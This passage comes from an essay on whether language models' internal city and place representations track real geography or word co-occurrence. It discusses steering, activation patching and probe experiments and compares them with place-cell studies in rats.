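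In the other experiment, GPT-Neo itself had to complete a sentence saying which country a city was in. Eighty small pushes towards the true location raised its accuracy by only 0.18 percentage points, and the right country was among its top five guesses 0.35 points more often. Eighty pushes away from the true location reduced both measures almost to zero. The model's raw score for the right country rose by an average of 0.0118 with the pushes towards the true location and fell by 9.25 with the pushes away. If its other scores had stayed the same, the rise would have increased the odds of the right answer by about 1%, and the fall would have divided them by about 10,000.

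Chen and colleagues suggest that the model was already close to its best, so better information about location couldn't help much. The method may also explain part of the difference. If every push changed the probe's error by 5%, eighty pushes towards the true location would shrink an error of 500 kilometres to about 8, while eighty pushes the other way would increase it to about 25,000. No two places on Earth are that far apart. Activity that extreme could ruin the model's answer whatever the model normally uses it for.

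Williams argues that the experiment used the wrong measure of success. Both models had learned only to predict words in text, so he thinks Chen and colleagues should have measured how probable the answers were, not whether they were true. The true answer is also the probable one for most cities, but the test depends on the exceptions. He also objects that the experiment changed only the match with geography. Increasing the match with co-occurrence might have had an equal or larger effect.

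Barenholtz found that probes owe most of their accuracy to getting the country right. If the same is true of GPT-Neo, pushing the model towards a city's true coordinates mostly pushes it towards the right country, which would help it name that country even if it had no map. Asking the model which of two cities in the same country is farther north would be a better test.

### Which answer counts as a success?

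Williams's point about measurement applies to any version of his test, because the standard for success depends on the kind of training. In his example, if Poland's capital moved to Kraków, the answer "Warsaw" would still succeed in next-word training as long as people kept writing it.

In training with human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and a second network, called a reward model, learns to predict which they prefer. The language model then trains on the reward model's scores. Even if the raters hear about the move, a reward model trained on their earlier choices will keep giving "Warsaw" a high score until someone collects new ratings.

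Reinforcement on tasks can tie a network's success more directly to the world, depending on what produces the reward. Suppose a network works as an office assistant and gets a reward only if its letters arrive. If Poland's parliament has moved to Kraków with the rest of the government, a letter to the parliament in Warsaw fails, even if most texts still place it there. But if a program grades the assistant by comparing its addresses with an old list, "Warsaw" earns the reward.

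The same change can therefore help a network by one standard and harm it by another. Strengthening the link between Poland and Kraków would make the network worse at predicting old-fashioned sentences about Poland but better at delivering letters. Anyone who runs Williams's test has to choose the standard first and justify that choice by how the network was trained.

### The closest experiments so far

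No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have pushed the same network's geometry towards geography and towards co-occurrence and compared the effects. Several have pushed activity in a spatial direction without testing an alternative. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) reports steering a model's activity along directions that seemed to encode relations such as "left of" and "above". When the model was asked where an object was, its answer matched the push 74.3% of the time. However, a push that only made the word "left" more likely would have had the same result.

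De Sabbata, Baiju and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Geographic Relative Space in Large Language Models through Activation Patching*, gave Gemma 2 2B sentences about 249 places in the United Kingdom. Some sentences said the place was near a city, and others gave its distance from the city, from five miles to a thousand. The researchers copied activity from the "near" sentences into the others, a method called activation patching, and checked whether the model's predictions became more like those for "near". The effect was generally stronger for longer distances, but weaker for "a hundred miles" and "a thousand miles", which people may not mean literally. These preliminary results show where in the model the wording matters, but not whether the model treats "near" as a distance or as a word that tends to appear with certain city names.

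The most detailed of these experiments is by Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. For each day, they averaged the model's activity over the questions with that answer, then fitted a smooth curve through the averages. The curve was a loop with the days in order. They moved the activity from one day to another in 50 steps, either along the curve or in a straight line.

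Along the curve, the model's answer moved through the days in order, from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday. On the straight path, which cuts across the loop, the answer tended to jump between days that weren't next to each other. The researchers also measured how far the model's probabilities strayed from those it produces without interference. For days of the week, the total was 0.34 along the curve and 0.93 along the straight path. For months, the totals were 0.36 and 1.09. They then worked in reverse, searching for activity that would make the answers change in a natural order, and the paths they found were closer to the curve than straight paths were.

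This is good evidence that the order of the days inside the model affects what it does, which is one requirement of Williams's test. But the experiment compared two paths through the model's activity, not two possible targets outside the model. The calendar and the statistics of text both put Tuesday between Monday and Wednesday, so following the loop is consistent with either target.

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* does compare two candidate structures, by training networks further rather than pushing their activity. One of its tests used Othello, a board game in which players take turns placing discs. The researchers trained networks to predict moves from records of games. Two different boards can allow the same legal moves, so a network could do well by representing either the board or only the moves it allows. To find out which, the researchers gave every board a random label, 0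 or 1, trained a network further on a few labelled games, and looked at how it labelled the rest. They repeated this with many sets of labels and calculated

$$d=1-\Pr\big[\hat m(x)=\hat m(x')\big],$$

where $\hat m(x)$ is the label that the network gives to game $x$, and $x$ and $x'$ are games that have reached different boards. A network that generalised from the boards would have about the same $d$ whether or not the two boards allowed the same moves. In all five types of network, $d$ was lower when they did. When the researchers trained a network to reconstruct the board, its wrong boards often still allowed exactly the right moves.

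The researchers applied the same method to a network that predicted planets' orbits almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ above 0.9999. They trained it further to predict the force on each planet, then looked for a formula that fitted its predictions. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, none of them close to Newton's law of gravitation.

The Othello result suggests that the set of possible moves is a better candidate for the network's target than the board is. The dispute over place cells involves a similar choice between routes and layout. But the method tests how a network generalises after further training, and the network may have relied on something different before that training.

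### What researchers can do to a network but not to a rat

These tests are much easier to run on a network than on a brain. Researchers can change one part of a network's activity, run it again on the same input, and know that nothing else was different when they made the change. A rat learns from each run, so its brain is slightly different at the start of the next. Mace writes in *Vehicle Indeterminacy in Memory Neuroscience* that interventions in the brain also change several things at once, and experimenters can't hold the rest of the brain steady to find out which change mattered.

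Researchers can also record every unit in an artificial network. Gurnee and Tegmark found individual units in Llama-2 that reliably encode spatial coordinates. Even large recordings from rats, such as those of Vollan and colleagues, cover only a tiny fraction of the brain's neurons.

Perhaps the greatest advantage is that researchers can change a network's training data. They could train two copies from the same starting point, one on ordinary text and the other on that text plus thousands of sentences that mention the border towns together without saying where they are, such as lists of towns with chess clubs. In the second copy's text, the towns would still be separated by a closed border but would appear together more often. By varying the added sentences, researchers could create a mismatch between geography and co-occurrence for as many pairs of towns as they liked, then run Williams's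 test on the result.

The extra sentences might not move the towns' patterns far. When Karkada and colleagues erased the direct links between months, thousands of other words kept the circle in place. Words for local food, weather and politics probably support locations in a similar way. Retraining a large model is also expensive, and outside researchers can't repeat the training of a commercial model if its developer keeps the text secret.

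Rats are easier to study than language models in one respect. Experimenters can lock a door in a maze, which changes the routes but leaves the walls where they were. This lets them separate a map of space from a prediction of experience without touching the brain. With a language model's training text, it is hard to change how often people mention two towns together without also changing what the text implies about those towns.

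### Candidates that agree almost everywhere

Williams's test can't work if the two structures match perfectly, because any change towards one is also a change towards the other. On the long, straight track from the earlier toy case, we could calculate distance exactly from expected visits, so no change to a place cell's firing could improve its match with only one of the two.

A push's effect can also be hard to detect when the two possible targets agree on almost every case. Suppose geography and co-occurrence disagree about only 20 city pairs in 1,000, and a push improves the network's answers on those pairs by 10 percentage points. Its overall score rises by only 0.2 points, about as much as accuracy rose in the experiment by Chen and colleagues. Researchers would need to score the disputed pairs separately, and those pairs may be unusual in other ways.

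Barenholtz recommends looking for places whose described location differs from what their names and associated words suggest. An example would be a town in Argentina called New Warsaw, with Polish street names and a Polish newspaper. A network that relied on word associations should put it near Poland.

The dispute over place cells has the same problem when an animal roams an open box, because places that are close together also tend to follow one another in the animal's experience. Experimenters can separate the two by locking doors or training new habits. Researchers working with existing text can only search it for cases where the possible targets differ.

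### Probes that bring their own map

To shift a network's activity along a geographic direction, researchers need to know which changes correspond to moving north or west, and they usually learn this from a probe trained on real coordinates. The probe will use whatever best predicts longitude. Barenholtz looked for the words whose static vectors were most similar to those of eastern and western place names. The eastern matches included British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", and the western matches included the names of American universities. If a probe in a language model relies on similar clues, a push towards the west may partly be a push towards American English. It could still make the model more likely to answer "United States", and the researchers would think they had changed the location the model represents.

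Distributed alignment search, a more flexible method, makes this problem worse. Researchers start with a hypothesis about the steps a network carries out, then train a transformation of its activity so that swapping part of the transformed activity changes the output as the hypothesis predicts. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) cites an argument by Sutter and colleagues that, under certain assumptions, a sufficiently powerful nonlinear transformation can match any such hypothesis to a network. The transformation could then be performing the computation that the researchers attribute to the network.

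A fairer version of Williams's test would train two probes with the same form and number of dimensions, one for geography and one for co-occurrence.

Neuroscientists face a milder version of this problem, because they also choose the structure they compare with the cells' firing. But their choice doesn't affect whether a rat's cells change their firing when the rat meets a locked door.

### Different answers in different layers

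A network may not have a single target. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) tested language models on several kinds of spatial reasoning. Probes recovered spatial quantities from the middle layers only moderately well, with a best $R^2$ of about 0.4. Patching activity in those layers reliably changed the models' answers, but the features were mostly specific to one kind of task and didn't persist across the network's layers.

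An early layer might therefore arrange cities by which words appear near their names, a middle layer by location, and a late layer by which name is likely to come next. Williams's test would give a different result in each, and all of the results could be right. But researchers could mislead themselves by searching for a layer that gives the answer they want. In a network with 32 layers, a test with a 5% false-positive rate will wrongly favour geography in one or two of them on average. Researchers can guard against this by choosing the layer in advance or reporting the results for all of them.

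Place cells have a similar complication, since CA1 fields in a familiar room hardly responded to locked doors, while replays involving some cells of the same kind went round new barriers. Researchers must also choose which part of the system to examine. Mace describes disagreement over whether memories are in molecules, synapses or groups of neurons. For a hippocampal map, the relevant structure might be the cells' firing or the strength of the connections between them, and the two could have different targets. In a network, the choice is among single units, directions and curves.

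### Activity that never occurs naturally

An intervention can produce the right answer for the wrong reason if it pushes a network's activity outside its normal range. Grant and colleagues show how easily this happens. Suppose a network's natural activity for some category fills a disc of radius 1 around the origin, including the points (1, 0) and (0, 1). Patching the first number of (1, 0) into (0, 1) produces (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and outside the disc. Grant and colleagues tested three common methods on real networks, and all three produced activity that differed from the networks' natural activity.

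Some of these departures don't matter. If the next layer multiplies the activity $h$ by a table of weights $W$, and a change $v$ satisfies $Wv=0$, then $W(h+v)=Wh$ and that layer's output stays the same. Others switch on pathways that the network doesn't normally use, and these might lead to the answer the researchers predicted. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) points out that in a real network there is no independent record of which interventions worked for the right reason.

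This is a serious problem for Williams's test, because the test gives the network a geometry it doesn't have. If the network's patterns already resemble co-occurrence more than geography, matching geography requires larger changes, which are more likely to take the activity outside its normal range. The push towards geography might then do harm simply because it was larger, and the test would favour co-occurrence. In the four-pair example, both pushes were the same size only because the network's distances started halfway between the two maps.

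Researchers can reduce the problem by making small, equal pushes in both directions and comparing them with pushes of the same size towards a scrambled map. They can also follow the natural curve of the activity, as Wurgaft and colleagues did. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) likewise found that pushing activity in a straight line tended to take a model's predictions "off the data manifold", and that following the curve kept them closer to the intended result. Grant and colleagues added a penalty that kept altered activity closer to normal without making the intervention less accurate. But if geography and co-occurrence differ most away from the curve, staying on it makes them harder to tell apart.

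Locking doors and moving rewards avoids this difficulty because the rat's cells still respond normally. But such experiments don't show whether the cells' firing affects what the rat does. Neuroscientists who stimulated place cells directly would also risk producing unnatural activity, and they would be less likely to detect it.

### Disagreements about the task

The hardest problem is deciding what the network is supposed to be doing. A map of cities might form during a language model's next-word training, then survive the later stage of human feedback because it also helps the model give answers that raters like. Both stages would then help explain why the model has the map. Williams accepts that different standards of success could lead to different conclusions about which match the network exploits. Changing the map to fit real geography more closely might make the model's answers truer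 but its predictions of ordinary text worse. People who agreed on every measurement could therefore still disagree about the target, because they disagreed about which result counted as success.

A rat's tasks are less open to argument, since finding food clearly matters to it. But if the same place cells have one target in planning and another in evaluation, an experimenter who scored only the rat's routes would find the planning target, while one who scored only its expectations of food might find the evaluation target.
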